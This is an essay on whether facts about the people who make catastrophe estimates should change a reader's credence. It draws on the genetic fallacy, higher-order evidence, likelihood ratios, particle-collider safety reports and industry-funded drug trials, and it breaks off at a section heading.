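# Whether facts about who makes catastrophe estimates should change our credence

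## The genetic fallacy and higher-order evidence

An existential catastrophe is an event that kills all humans or permanently destroys most of humanity's future prospects. None has happened, so nobody can calculate a rate from past cases. Estimates of the probability instead rely on partial evidence, models and a good deal of personal judgment. Physicists, philosophers, forecasters and engineers have all published such estimates. Readers often respond by asking about the estimator, the person or group that produced the number, such as whether she is an activist or works for the company whose product poses the risk. Logic textbooks have long warned against relying on such questions, but epistemologists, who study knowledge and rational belief, have more recently found a use for them.

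In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team (alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend), publicly agreed. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reported that he put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. A few days later the writer Richard Seymour replied in Jacobin with *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He addressed both the theory that AI systems could acquire dangerous goals and people like Hubinger, whose employer wants investment. According to Seymour, when insiders warn that their product could end the human race, they mean that their own work matters more than anything and deserves enormous investment.

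Hubinger's defenders can object that this is a genetic fallacy, the mistake of treating the origin of a belief as if it settled whether the belief is true. The philosophers Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel named the fallacy in 1934, distinguishing how someone came upon a scientific theory from how well the evidence supports it. Erol, in *Genetic Fallacy and Its Application to an Anti-Immigrant Argument*, describes it as confusing an account of a claim's source with a justification of the claim. The chemist August Kekulé, for example, said that he hit on the ring structure of benzene while dozing by a fire, when he seemed to see a snake seize its own tail. A dream is poor evidence about chemistry, but benzene does have a ring structure, which chemists know from experiments that don't depend on how Kekulé thought of it.

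A circumstantial ad hominem attacks a claim by pointing to its author's interests or situation. It goes wrong when the author has offered an argument and the critic answers with a remark about the author. If an oil company's geologist argues from seismic data that a rival's well will soon run dry, anyone can reanalyze the data, and the geologist's salary has no bearing on the result. Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy* treats evaluating the arguer and evaluating the argument as distinct activities, but it makes a large exception for cases where an idea's history is relevant to its present value. For example, a man who thinks it is ten past four because he glanced at a stopped clock has reason to doubt his belief when a friend tells him the clock has stopped. So calling it a fallacy to cite the origin of Hubinger's number does not settle the dispute. Someone who makes that charge still has to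 show that the origin is irrelevant to how far we should believe the number.

### Falsehood, weak evidence and dishonesty

A remark about an estimator's job can mean that the estimate is false, that we have less reason to believe it, or that its author is dishonest. People switch between these claims mid-argument and often rebut one that nobody has made.

Coxon, for instance, insisted that the warning was "not a marketing stunt". That answers a charge of dishonesty, but Seymour grants that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on the neural networks behind today's AI, does not allege dishonesty either. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he said that many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", and called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "completely deluded".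 Deluded people believe what they say, so proof of Amodei's sincerity would not answer LeCun's complaint that Amodei's beliefs do not respond properly to the facts.

A claim can serve its speaker's interests and still be true. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that talk of extinction helps to sell AI whether or not the speakers intend it to, but allows that the risks can be real. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn of extinction in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, make a similar point in its online supplement, *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*. They argue that whether a danger is profitable to discuss has no bearing on whether it is real. They concede that the profit motive "can tell us a little about how much to trust the CEOs", but urge readers to examine the arguments about AI without considering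 the executives.

The claim at issue here is that facts about an estimator can give us less reason to believe an estimate without making it false or its author a liar. *red teaming existential risk from ai*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes ways in which clever people reason badly and recommends judging an argument on its merits, whatever the pedigree of its proponent. This advice is sound for anyone who can follow and judge the arguments, but it helps much less with a bare figure such as "more than 10%", which is a conclusion presented with little argument. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, complains that with such numbers "We're being asked to trust the source, not the method." Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, calls them subjective credences, meaning how strongly someone believes a claim, expressed as a probability.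 With only a source to assess, Gold predictably turns to Hubinger's résumé, noting that Hubinger finished college in 2019 and has less than ten years of professional experience.

Shendruk and Gold conclude that the number is worth nothing. That is a much stronger claim than that it is worth less because of who produced it, and the person's résumé alone cannot establish it. But they are right to treat the number as testimony. When a reader believes a figure on someone's word, information about that person bears on how good the evidence is.

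### The pilot at altitude

Philosophers call evidence of this kind higher-order evidence. It concerns how well someone is placed to judge the first-order evidence, which bears directly on the question. If the question is the risk from asteroids, records of past impacts are first-order evidence. The standard example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* sets out at length, concerns a pilot called Aisha.

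Aisha is flying a small unpressurized plane and wonders whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She reads her gauges, dials and maps, which together support a 99% credence that she does, and she correctly concludes that she has enough. Then she checks her altitude and realizes she is at serious risk of hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs reasoning while leaving the victim feeling clear-headed. She knows that pilots who do this kind of calculation at this height get it right only half the time. The altimeter reading has no bearing on how much fuel is in the tank. Should it change her credence that she can reach Hawaii?

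Most people's first reaction is that she should lower her confidence, perhaps to about 50% if she has no other evidence either way, but it is hard to explain why. Her gauges still read what they read a minute ago. Suppose the readings strictly entail that she has enough fuel. They still entail it after she looks at the altimeter, because new information does not cancel an entailment. If rationality requires us to believe what our evidence entails, then Aisha violates that requirement by following the advice to doubt. We could add an exception for hypoxia to the requirement. But Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, a philosopher who rejects this kind of doubt, points out that Aisha could have grounds to doubt the amended requirement too, and then the rule for applying it, with no obvious place to stop.

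Defenders of lower confidence must also explain why Aisha can't argue that she got the right answer and must therefore be immune to hypoxia. They appeal to some form of the independence requirement, the rule that a reason to distrust someone, or to keep trusting oneself, must not rest on the conclusion in dispute. Thomas Kelly objects that this rule makes rationality too easy, because a pilot who botched the sum and a pilot who did it perfectly would both set their work aside, arrive at 50% and count as equally reasonable. David Christensen replies that a person can respond well to one part of the evidence after responding badly to another, and that the pilot who made no mistake at any step is still the more rational of the two.

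Some philosophers think Aisha should keep her confidence. On this view, known as the steadfast view, her calculation was correct and her evidence supports the answer, so she may dismiss the suggestion that her evidence supports anything else. Michael Titelbaum defends a neighboring position with the slogan that "mistakes about rationality are mistakes of rationality", meaning that a fully rational person would never misjudge what rationality requires in her situation. The main difficulty is that this looks dogmatic. If Aisha flies passengers out over the Pacific relying on a calculation that she knows pilots in her condition get wrong half the time, hardly anyone would call her reasonable, even if the plane lands safely. Being right also feels the same to a steadfast pilot as being wrong does to a hypoxic one, so both will follow the advice to keep their confidence if their reasoning was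 good.

A third group splits the levels, letting each piece of evidence affect only the belief it is directly about. On this view, Aisha should stay confident that she has enough fuel, because the gauges support it, and should also believe that her evidence probably does not support her confidence, because the altimeter supports that. This puts her at odds with herself, a condition philosophers call epistemic akrasia. Whiting, in *Recent Work on Higher-Order Evidence*, gives the example of a detective whose clues point to a butler's innocence but whose assistant says that it would be irrational to draw that conclusion. If the detective splits the levels, he believes both that the butler is innocent and that it is irrational to think so. He therefore lets the butler go while advising his colleagues to prevent him from doing so. Sophie Horowitz adds that if Aisha splits the levels on twenty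 flights in a row, she can judge all twenty of her own answers correct and conclude from this record that altitude has never affected her.

Of the three, lowering one's confidence seems to face the most theoretical problems, though it also seems the least problematic as advice to pilots. The dispute continues, but however it ends, higher-order evidence against a conclusion is not evidence for the opposite conclusion. Aisha's altitude would have unsettled her just as much if she had worked out that she was short of fuel, so she has not learned that her tank is empty. Whiting makes the same point about the assistant, who might add that it would also be irrational to believe the butler guilty.

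### Hearing the answer over the radio

So far Aisha has been doubting her own reasoning. Doubting another person's report is different, and in most respects easier. Christensen (2010) illustrates the difference in *Higher-Order Evidence*. A volunteer in an experiment drinks a cup of coffee and solves a small logic puzzle: all bulls are fierce and Ferdinand is not a fierce bull, so Ferdinand is not a bull. The experimenters then reveal that the coffee contained a drug that makes most people fail at this sort of puzzle while feeling fine. Christensen argues that the volunteer's confidence should fall sharply. A friend who has drunk nothing, and who knows everything the volunteer knows, including the fact about the coffee, has no reason to think any differently about Ferdinand, because the friend isn't relying on the volunteer's reasoning.

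Suppose a controller on the ground is in radio contact with Aisha. If she reads out all her gauges correctly and he does the sum himself, his calculation screens off her altitude, which means that her altitude then makes no difference to the probability that she has enough fuel. If he hears only the words "I have enough", her altitude is one of the most useful things he could know. It is ordinary evidence, like a nurse's evidence that a thermometer sticks. The puzzle about setting aside good evidence does not arise for him, because he never had the gauge readings. A philosopher who tells Aisha to stand by her sum can therefore still tell the controller not to rely on it.

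Someone who reads Hubinger's figure in a newspaper is in the controller's position, with only the conclusion to go on. Hubinger is in the pilot's position. He has to decide how to respond to the possibility that his salary, his colleagues and his years in the field might have biased his judgment, and the three camps disagree about people like him. Many readers are somewhere in between. They have followed some of the arguments about AI, found them partly convincing, and rely on experts for the rest. They can use an expert's opinion as a check on their own thinking, as Christensen says of one person's belief in relation to another's, and the expert's reliability matters to the extent that they rely on it.

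### What a report is worth

The reader's version of the problem has a formula. Bayes' theorem, the rule in probability theory for revising a credence in the light of new evidence, takes a convenient form when one writes credences as odds:

odds on H after the report = odds on H before the report × [probability of the report if H is true ÷ probability of the report if H is false]

The quantity in square brackets is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. This ratio includes everything a listener needs to know about an estimator's reliability.

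Let H be the claim that an assessor with all the relevant evidence and no faults of reasoning would put the risk of catastrophe above 10%. H is defined by this assessor's estimate because the catastrophe's failure to happen would not by itself make an estimate of 10% false. Such an estimate gives a 90% chance of no catastrophe. Suppose a reader starts with a credence of 10% in H, or odds of 1 to 9. This 10% is how strongly the reader believes H, and is unrelated to the 10% level of risk that H mentions.

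Now suppose a neutral estimator announces that the risk is high, and that such a person would do so with probability 0.6 if H is true and 0.1 if H is false. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.1, or 6. This raises the odds on H from 1:9 to 6:9, so the reader's credence in H rises from 10% to 6/15, or 40%.

An estimator with a motive to raise the alarm might call the risk high with probability 0.9 if H is true and 0.6 if it is false. The ratio is then only 1.5, so the odds become 1.5 to 9 and the reader's credence rises from 10% to about 14%. An estimator who would call the risk high whether or not H is true has a ratio of 1, so the reader's credence stays at 10%. The table also shows the results when the same people call the risk low.

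| Estimator | Says "high" if H is true | Says "high" if H is false | Likelihood ratio of "high" | Credence in H after "high" | Credence in H after "low" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | 40% | 4.7% |
| Motivated | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | about 14% | 2.7% |
| Says "high" regardless | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10% | never says it |

An unreliable report leaves the reader at or near the prior, the credence held before the report came in, not below it. This is easy to miss because learning about a motive can feel like a refutation. A reader who took the estimator for neutral went up to 40%, and on hearing of the motive has to come back down to 14%, which reverses most of the earlier rise but stays above the 10% prior. The report would bring the reader below 10% only if the estimator were more likely to say "high" when H is false than when it is true, which hardly any critic of AI companies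 alleges.

The same result holds in Aisha's case. If pilots at her altitude are right half the time whether or not they have enough fuel, her report "I have enough" has a likelihood ratio of 1. A controller who knows that nine in ten planes on this route carry enough fuel should therefore stay at 90%. Her lack of oxygen is no reason to drop to 50%, and certainly no reason to send out a rescue ship.

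If Seymour is right that insiders would issue the same warnings however large or small the danger was, the reader can disregard Hubinger's 10% and rely on the other evidence. Disregarding it gives no reason to think that AI is probably safe. Seymour's separate argument for a small danger is that a large language model has no goals of its own and so cannot form the dangerous ones that the theory needs. That argument is first-order evidence, and its strength does not depend on where Hubinger works.

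The last column of the table shows that when the estimator with a motive to raise the alarm calls the risk low, the reader's credence falls to 2.7%, lower than a neutral estimator could bring it. Critics of motivated estimators rarely mention this effect. The motive that makes testimony in line with an estimator's interest weak evidence also makes testimony against that interest strong evidence.

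A motive lowers the ratio only if it adds proportionally more false alarms than true ones. An estimator who says "high" with probability 0.9 when H is true and 0.15 when it is false says it 50% more often than the neutral one in either case, but has the same ratio of 6. So a critic who names a motive must also give some reason to think that it produces warnings where there is little to warn about. That reason can fail in several ways. Hubinger's interest may not run in the direction Seymour supposes, since The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* reported that his statement could complicate Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public. Alexander (2026) observes in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before Anthropic existed and before he worked in technology. If that is right, Amodei's present job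 did not cause his belief, and the job alone is a poor reason to lower his ratio. Whatever did cause the belief may still have been no better a guide to the truth.

The figures of 0.9 and 0.6 are invented for this example. Measuring them for a real estimator would require a long series of warnings and a way to find out afterwards which were justified, and no such series exists for existential catastrophe.

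## Collider safety reports: an argument outsiders can check

A reader who can check an estimator's calculation does not need a record of past warnings. In discussions of existential risk, the closest thing to Aisha reading out all her gauges is a set of papers about particle colliders, which smash protons or atomic nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. In 1999 and again in 2008, physicists examined whether a new collider could destroy the Earth, concluded that it could not, and published their reasons. Most of them worked for the laboratories involved or planned to use the machines.

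The first dispute was about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which Brookhaven National Laboratory built to collide gold nuclei. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson 2009), a law professor's history of the dispute, traces the scare to a letter in Scientific American asking whether RHIC might make a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it would not, but he mentioned strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter rich in strange quarks. If strangelets can be stable and negatively charged, one that came to rest in the ground could absorb nearby nuclei and keep growing until the planet was a dense ball about a hundred meters across. Wilczek called this "not plausible", but the press publicized the idea, and Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, for a report.

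### The Moon and the white dwarfs

In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, the revised version of their report, Jaffe, Busza and their two colleagues begin with theory. They explain that a strangelet would be cold and loosely bound while a collision is extremely hot, and they repeat the comparison of producing one to making an ice cube in a furnace. They then turn to the Moon, which has no atmosphere to stop the fast-moving nuclei in cosmic rays. Energetic iron nuclei hit iron nuclei in the lunar surface about 60 billion times a second. Over five billion years, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁷ seconds, that makes roughly 10²⁸ collisions, against the 2 × 10¹¹ that RHIC would produce in ten years. If one lunar collision had made a dangerous strangelet that came to rest, the Moon would now consist of strange matter. It does not, so such collisions must produce dangerous strangelets extremely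 rarely, if ever.

Anyone can redo the multiplication, but the comparison is weaker, as the safety report acknowledges. A cosmic ray hits a nucleus that is standing still, so whatever the collision produces keeps moving and may break up before it stops, whereas RHIC's beams meet head-on and their debris can end up nearly at rest. The result also depends on which lunar collisions resemble RHIC's closely enough to count. If iron nuclei at lower energies count, the chance of catastrophe over RHIC's lifetime is below 2 in 100 billion. If only iron at RHIC's full energy counts, the limit rises to 1 in 100,000, and if the nuclei must also be as heavy as gold, lunar collisions set no limit.

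Black holes came up again with the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at the European laboratory CERN. Under the usual theory of gravity, no foreseeable collider could make a black hole, but in 2001 several physicists pointed out that the LHC might make one every second if space has extra hidden dimensions. CERN answered in its 2003 safety report that these black holes would evaporate at once through the radiation that Stephen Hawking predicted in 1974. Nobody had observed this radiation, and in 2004 William Unruh, whose work had supported the prediction, wrote with a coauthor that whether black holes emit it was an open question. Unruh later said that physics would have to be really weird for black holes not to evaporate, but CERN now wanted a safety argument that did not depend on evaporation.

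Steven Giddings, of the University of California, and Michelangelo Mangano, of CERN, made such an argument in 2008. Johnson recounts it in five steps.

1. Suppose the LHC makes a black hole that does not evaporate. It is far smaller than an atom, and atoms are mostly empty space, so it grows only when it happens to run into a particle. If there are seven dimensions of space and time, it needs at least six billion years to consume the Earth, by which time the Sun will probably have done so. If there are five, it might need only 300,000 years, so slow growth alone is not reassuring enough.
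2. If the LHC can make such black holes, so can cosmic rays, many of which are at least as energetic.
3. The Earth's survival does not settle the matter. Black holes made by cosmic rays would be moving fast enough to pass straight through it, whereas one made in a head-on collision might stay.
4. A sufficiently dense star would stop the fast ones. Neutron stars are the densest, but their magnetic fields can slow incoming cosmic rays to below LHC energies. Some white dwarfs, the compact remains of ordinary stars, are massive enough and have weak enough fields.
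5. Any black hole that could threaten the Earth would have destroyed such a white dwarf long ago. Giddings and Mangano identified eight suitable white dwarfs, which astronomers can still see.

Someone who doubts the conclusion can say which step they think fails. Rainer Plaga, a German astrophysicist, did so within weeks. He argued that black holes smaller than the paper assumed might pass through a white dwarf, and that under another model a black hole might grow quickly on Earth without destroying stars. Giddings and Mangano replied within 19 days that Plaga had applied one of that model's formulas inconsistently. The two physicists who had proposed the model later argued, with a colleague, that the LHC was safe. According to Johnson, Giddings and Mangano never answered his point about the black holes' size.

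### The authors' employers

Few people can follow that exchange closely, and many of the critics looked instead at who wrote the papers. By Johnson's count, three of the four physicists who wrote the Brookhaven report planned to do experiments at RHIC, and later did. Three CERN theorists wrote the other main paper on RHIC while CERN was planning its own heavy-ion collisions, which would face the same objection. All five members of CERN's 2008 safety group came from its theory division. Mangano was one of them, and CERN had already granted Giddings a future visiting position.

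The Italian physicist Francesco Calogero complained in 2000 that colleagues seemed to care more about the public-relations effect of their statements than about objectivity. He proposed giving such questions to two teams, a blue team to assess the risk as objectively as possible and a red team to argue that the experiment is dangerous. Richard Posner, then a US federal appeals judge, concluded in his 2004 book *Catastrophe* that RHIC was probably not worth the risk, and noted that career concerns can influence scientists' judgment where the science is uncertain.

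Johnson wants courts to use facts of this kind. A judge asked to stop the LHC cannot recalculate how fast black holes grow, and every qualified witness has a stake in the answer. The judge can still ask how the assurances came about, what the scientists stood to lose by a different answer and whether their field punishes dissent. Johnson imagines a particle physicist with private doubts. She would be a laughingstock if she spoke out and the collider ran without harm, but if she got it stopped, her colleagues would blame her for ruining the best experiment of their generation, and nobody would ever learn whether she was right.

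If Johnson is right about her incentives, particle physicists would look almost unanimous whether the danger was small or zero. The likelihood ratio is then close to one, so their agreement is only weak evidence that the danger is zero, though Johnson still thinks a disaster is unlikely. These incentives have no effect on whether the eight white dwarfs exist.

Johnson also caught an exaggeration that a reader can confirm without knowing any physics. Giddings and Mangano had found "no risk of any significance". CERN's safety group, relying on their paper, wrote that there was "no conceivable danger", and the committee that reviewed the group's work wrote that the work excluded "any possibility" of danger. The evidence was the same each time. An interest in reassuring the public would explain the change in wording, and is a good reason to read the original paper instead of the summaries.

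### Kent's arithmetic

The most damaging criticism of the RHIC papers rested on arithmetic, not on their authors' jobs. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) examined how the physicists had described their own numbers. The CERN theorists had put the chance of catastrophe in RHIC's ten-year life below 2 in 100 million, and had added that it would be safe to run the machine for 500 million years. But 500 million years is 50 million ten-year runs, and 50 million times 2 in 100 million is 1, so their limit was compatible with a high probability of destroying the Earth during that time.

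Kent also multiplied the limit by the world's population, then about six billion, and got up to 120 expected deaths. Kent doubted that any government would authorize an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. The leader of the CERN authors called this multiplication "absurd". The result needs careful reading because 2 in 100 million is an upper limit, not an estimate. Kent stresses that the evidence is compatible with a risk of zero, and that the risk is exactly zero if current theory is right. Kent's only complaint was that the limit could not reassure anyone by itself, as the authors had suggested it could.

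The first version of the Brookhaven report derived limits of about 1 in 10,000 and 2 in 100,000 from less favorable assumptions about the Moon, and described these as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". Johnson took the phrase to show that particle physicists will accept risks to everyone else that most people would not. Kent suspected a mathematical slip. If a catastrophe at RHIC were almost certain, about 10,000 dangerous strangelets should have formed on the Moon, and its chance of escaping them all would be e^(−10,000), practically zero. The Moon's survival therefore all but rules out a near-certain catastrophe. But if the chance of a catastrophe were 1 in 10,000, only one dangerous strangelet should have formed there, and the Moon would have escaped with probability e^(−1), about 37%, so its survival is hardly any evidence against a risk of that size.

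A reader can confirm this without deciding whether the authors were reckless, biased or in a hurry. They dropped the remark about comfort, thanked Kent for correspondence on risk analysis, and wrote in the revised version that they would not try to decide what limit was acceptable. Kent also thanks CERN for financial support, so anyone who sorted the papers by funding would have grouped him with the people he was criticizing.

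Kent's published article also contained an error. It gave the Brookhaven authors' weakest limit as 1 in 5,000, twice the correct figure, and Johnson repeated the error in 2009. Johnson later queried the number, and Kent corrected it in 2015 with an acknowledgment. Johnson is a lawyer, but that had no bearing on whether the number was wrong.

### Does argument screen off authority?

Eliezer Yudkowsky had already given a general account of why such facts drop out. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Argument Screens Off Authority*, imagines that Barry, a famous geologist, and Charles, a fourteen-year-old delinquent, each assert something surprising about rocks. A listener sensibly believes Barry and doubts Charles. Then both present full technical cases, equally good, with references that check out. If the listener can follow them, Barry now has at best a minor advantage. Yudkowsky explains this with a causal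 diagram:

truth → argument → expert belief

When a claim is true there tend to be good arguments for it, and experts who meet those arguments come to believe it. Someone who knows only what the expert believes has to reason backward along both arrows: there is probably a good argument, so the claim is probably true. Someone who has the argument already can skip the expert:

P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

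The left side is the probability that the claim is true given both the argument and the expert's belief, and the right side is the probability given the argument alone. Yudkowsky compares this to a sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night and makes the sidewalk slippery 90% of the time it is on. We should put the chance of a slippery sidewalk at 9% if we know only that it is night, but at 90% if we know the sprinkler is on, at any time of day.

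A salary from CERN would be another cause of the expert's belief. If it affects nothing else, a reader who has the argument can ignore both the salary and the belief.

Yudkowsky concedes that in practice nobody can completely eliminate reliance on authority. A good authority is more likely to know of counterevidence, and hearing the evidence someone considered does not reveal what they missed. Judging a step in an argument can also take intuitions that come only with decades of experience. Yudkowsky would therefore give slightly more credence to a statement about probability from the physicist E. T. Jaynes than to the same statement from himself, though he has found a small error in one of Jaynes's books.

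The first concession matters most when authors have an interest in the conclusion. In the diagram, "argument" stands for all the relevant evidence and reasoning, but readers have only what the authors chose to publish. If an interest makes authors more likely to leave out an awkward consideration, knowing about the interest gives readers some information about what may be missing. This is a reason to search for omissions, as Plaga did, but it weakens as more people search and find none.

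The economist Robin Hanson replied to Yudkowsky that people rarely present a full technical case to an audience able to follow it, and that published arguments are often a small part of what convinced their authors. The RHIC report fits this description well. Jaffe and colleagues wrote that they did not consider the cosmic-ray limits central to their case, because basic physics had already persuaded them that the machine was safe. An outsider who checks the Moon calculation is therefore checking the part that Jaffe and colleagues relied on least. The theoretical part also contains numbers, but judging how far to trust the models behind them is the kind of skill that takes decades to learn.

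Yudkowsky answered that people usually make the opposite mistake, deferring to authority even when they could partly evaluate the argument. In 2024 another commenter objected that many people now defer too little because they wrongly believe they can follow a technical argument, and that even if they understand most of it, one flaw in the rest can ruin it. Both warnings apply to the colliders. Readers can check Kent's corrections with only multiplication and an exponential, but evaluating Plaga's point about the size of black holes requires a specialist. A reader who has successfully checked Kent's arithmetic may overestimate his ability to judge Plaga's physics.

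A related dispute broke out in 2025 on LessWrong, a forum that hosts Yudkowsky's essay. Some users had complained about people who criticize others' posts but rarely write their own, comparing them to coaches who have never played the sport. One writer replied that a critic's record of writing posts is irrelevant. A commenter had recently pointed out a mathematical error in one of his posts, and he said the correction would have been just as good if a language model had written it. He conceded that a commenter's record can matter when readers are unsure whether a comment is right, but he saw little reason to think that people who write posts make better critics.

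His opponents emphasized how much work checking takes. One observed that a reader who knows a commenter to be good at mathematics can accept a correction at once, while other readers must work through it or wait for someone else to do so. A moderator added that criticism takes little effort to produce and often a lot to evaluate, so people need some way to choose whom to engage with. This is a good reason to use a critic's record when deciding what to read, and the collider physicists had to make such choices. Otto Rössler, a chaos theorist who had trained in immunology, calculated that the LHC might end the world in about five years. CERN did not reply formally, but it asked Hermann Nicolai, a specialist in gravity, to comment. Nicolai called the argument invalid and internally inconsistent. Rössler's background was relevant to how much of CERN's time the argument deserved, but it mattered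 very little once someone competent had worked through the argument.

### The chance that the argument fails

A reader who has followed every step of the white-dwarf argument and found no mistake should still not be certain that there is none. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for this remaining doubt. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound:

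P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not-A) × P(not-A)

A safety report can supply only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. The second term of the formula covers the possibility that the argument is flawed, and for very small risks this term can be much larger than the first.

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion, its argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, and the risk is 1 in 10,000 if it does fail. The case where the argument holds contributes about one in a billion to the total risk. The case where it fails contributes 1/1,000 × 1/10,000, or one in 10 million. The total is about one in 10 million, roughly a hundred times the stated risk, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error. Adding one in 10 million to a moderate estimate, such as 10%, would make no noticeable difference.

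A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received the scrutiny that the top ones do. The argument in the CERN theorists' paper on RHIC has about 30 steps, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw. A flaw can lie in the theory, in the model that applies the theory to the case, or in the calculation. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the underlying theory and had every reason to be careful. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

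Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed the same kind of flaw in RHIC's safety case after the machine had been running for five years. Observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Their corrected calculation still put the risk below one in a trillion per year. Nothing about the original authors' jobs pointed to this flaw, and a panel with no connection to Brookhaven could easily have missed it too.

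Facts about the authors enter the formula through P(A). Ord and colleagues expect bias to arise mainly when people build a model, since someone hoping for a particular answer can reach it through a series of individually defensible choices. They apply this both to protesters who hope to find danger and to advocates who hope to find safety. The table uses invented failure rates to show what follows if a conflict of interest makes a flaw ten times as likely. The stated risk is still one in a billion, and the risk if the argument fails is still 1 in 10,000.

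| Case | Chance that the whole argument fails | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| One argument, disinterested authors | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 10 million |
| One argument, authors with an interest | 1 in 100 | about 1 in a million |
| Two independent arguments | 1 in a million | about 1.1 in a billion |
| Two arguments, sharing a tenth of their flaws | about 1 in 10,000 | about 11 in a billion |
| Reader ignores the report | not applicable | 1 in 10,000 |

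The interest multiplies the reader's estimate of the risk by ten, although the published calculation is the same. This is consistent with Yudkowsky's equation, because the increase comes entirely from flaws the reader has not been able to rule out. Distrust can at most lead him to ignore the report, so it cannot raise his estimate above P(X|not-A), the risk he would assign without the report.

For the colliders, that ceiling may be very low. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, described ways the cosmic-ray limits could fail, but noted that these did not affect the theoretical arguments against dangerous strangelets. How low the ceiling is, though, is a matter of judgment. Ord and colleagues think hardly anyone has a good idea of how likely disaster is if CERN's safety argument is unsound, and argue that CERN should have commissioned more work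 on this question before relying on its report.

Independent checking helps more than anything else in the table. With two independent arguments, both must fail before the reader is exposed, so the risk falls almost to the stated figure. Ord and colleagues say Giddings and Mangano offer three layers of defense: black holes should evaporate; if they don't, they should be unable to shed their electric charge, so ordinary matter would stop those made by cosmic rays and the Earth's survival would count as evidence of safety after all; and if they are both stable and neutral, the dense stars show that they grow too slowly to matter. But the layers are not fully independent. The same two people wrote all three, and as Kent says of RHIC, limits drawn from astronomy rely on theoretical assumptions that could fail together with the theory. In the table, if two arguments share even a tenth of their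 flaws, the overall risk is ten times what it would be with full independence.

It therefore matters who does the checking and what they publish. Physicists' organizations in the United States and Britain endorsed CERN's 2008 report, but readers of an endorsement have to take it on trust that someone found no serious mistake. An endorser's ties to the laboratory therefore matter for the same reason the authors' ties did. Johnson suspects that few people have both the training and the incentive to work through Giddings and Mangano's paper in detail. A checker who finds an error can show it to everyone, as Kent did, and his funding is then irrelevant. If he finds none, he can publish an independent calculation for others to test, but he has no comparable way to prove that he looked hard enough.

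## Industry-funded drug trials: measuring what an interest does to results

Nobody knows how much ties to CERN or Brookhaven affected the collider papers, because only a handful of such papers exist and physicists without ties wrote hardly any of them. Medicine has thousands of clinical trials. Drug companies pay for many of them, governments and universities pay for others, and most reports name the funder, so researchers can compare the two groups and measure how results differ when the funder has something to sell.

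Andreas Lundh and four colleagues did this for Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. They collected 75 papers that had each compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with other studies. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, these papers covered more than 8,000 trials. In *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), they reported that sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to have results favorable to the sponsor's product and 1.34 times as likely to draw favorable conclusions. By the first ratio, if 50 of every 100 independent trials favored a drug, about 64 of every 100 sponsored trials would. Conclusions also agreed with results less often in sponsored studies. A reader can correct for that by reading the results directly, as with CERN's summaries of the black-hole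 paper.

The Cochrane reviewers found no sign that companies get these results by running worse trials. Sponsored and independent trials did equally well at randomly assigning patients to treatments, keeping track of them and reporting all outcomes. Sponsored trials did better at blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. The reviewers concluded that industry sponsorship introduces a bias that the standard checklists miss. One of them, Lisa Bero, told the University of Sydney (2017) that there was "no validated way to detect or evaluate these subtle but systematic biases".

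A more innocent possibility is that companies know which of their drugs are promising and pay mainly for trials of those. Sponsored trials would then report more good results because they test better drugs.

### The same two drugs with different funders

The economist Tamar Oostrom separated these explanations by comparing trials of the same drugs. Wyeth, for example, sold the antidepressant Effexor, and Eli Lilly sold Prozac. Effexor did better than Prozac in twelve of the fourteen trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three trials with other funding.

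*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) estimates that a drug's advantage over the other treatments in its trial looks 49% larger when its manufacturer is involved, based on 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. Companies also test better drugs and choose weaker competitors for them. Both habits inflate the gap in a simple comparison of sponsored and independent trials, but neither can explain a gap between trials that compare the same two treatments.

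Most of this advantage came from leaving trials unpublished. When Oostrom added unpublished trials to the data, the effect of sponsorship shrank. The effect was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require that trials be registered in advance. Oostrom found little sign that sponsors got the advantage by changing the dose, the length of the trial or the kind of patient.

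### From an excess to a likelihood ratio

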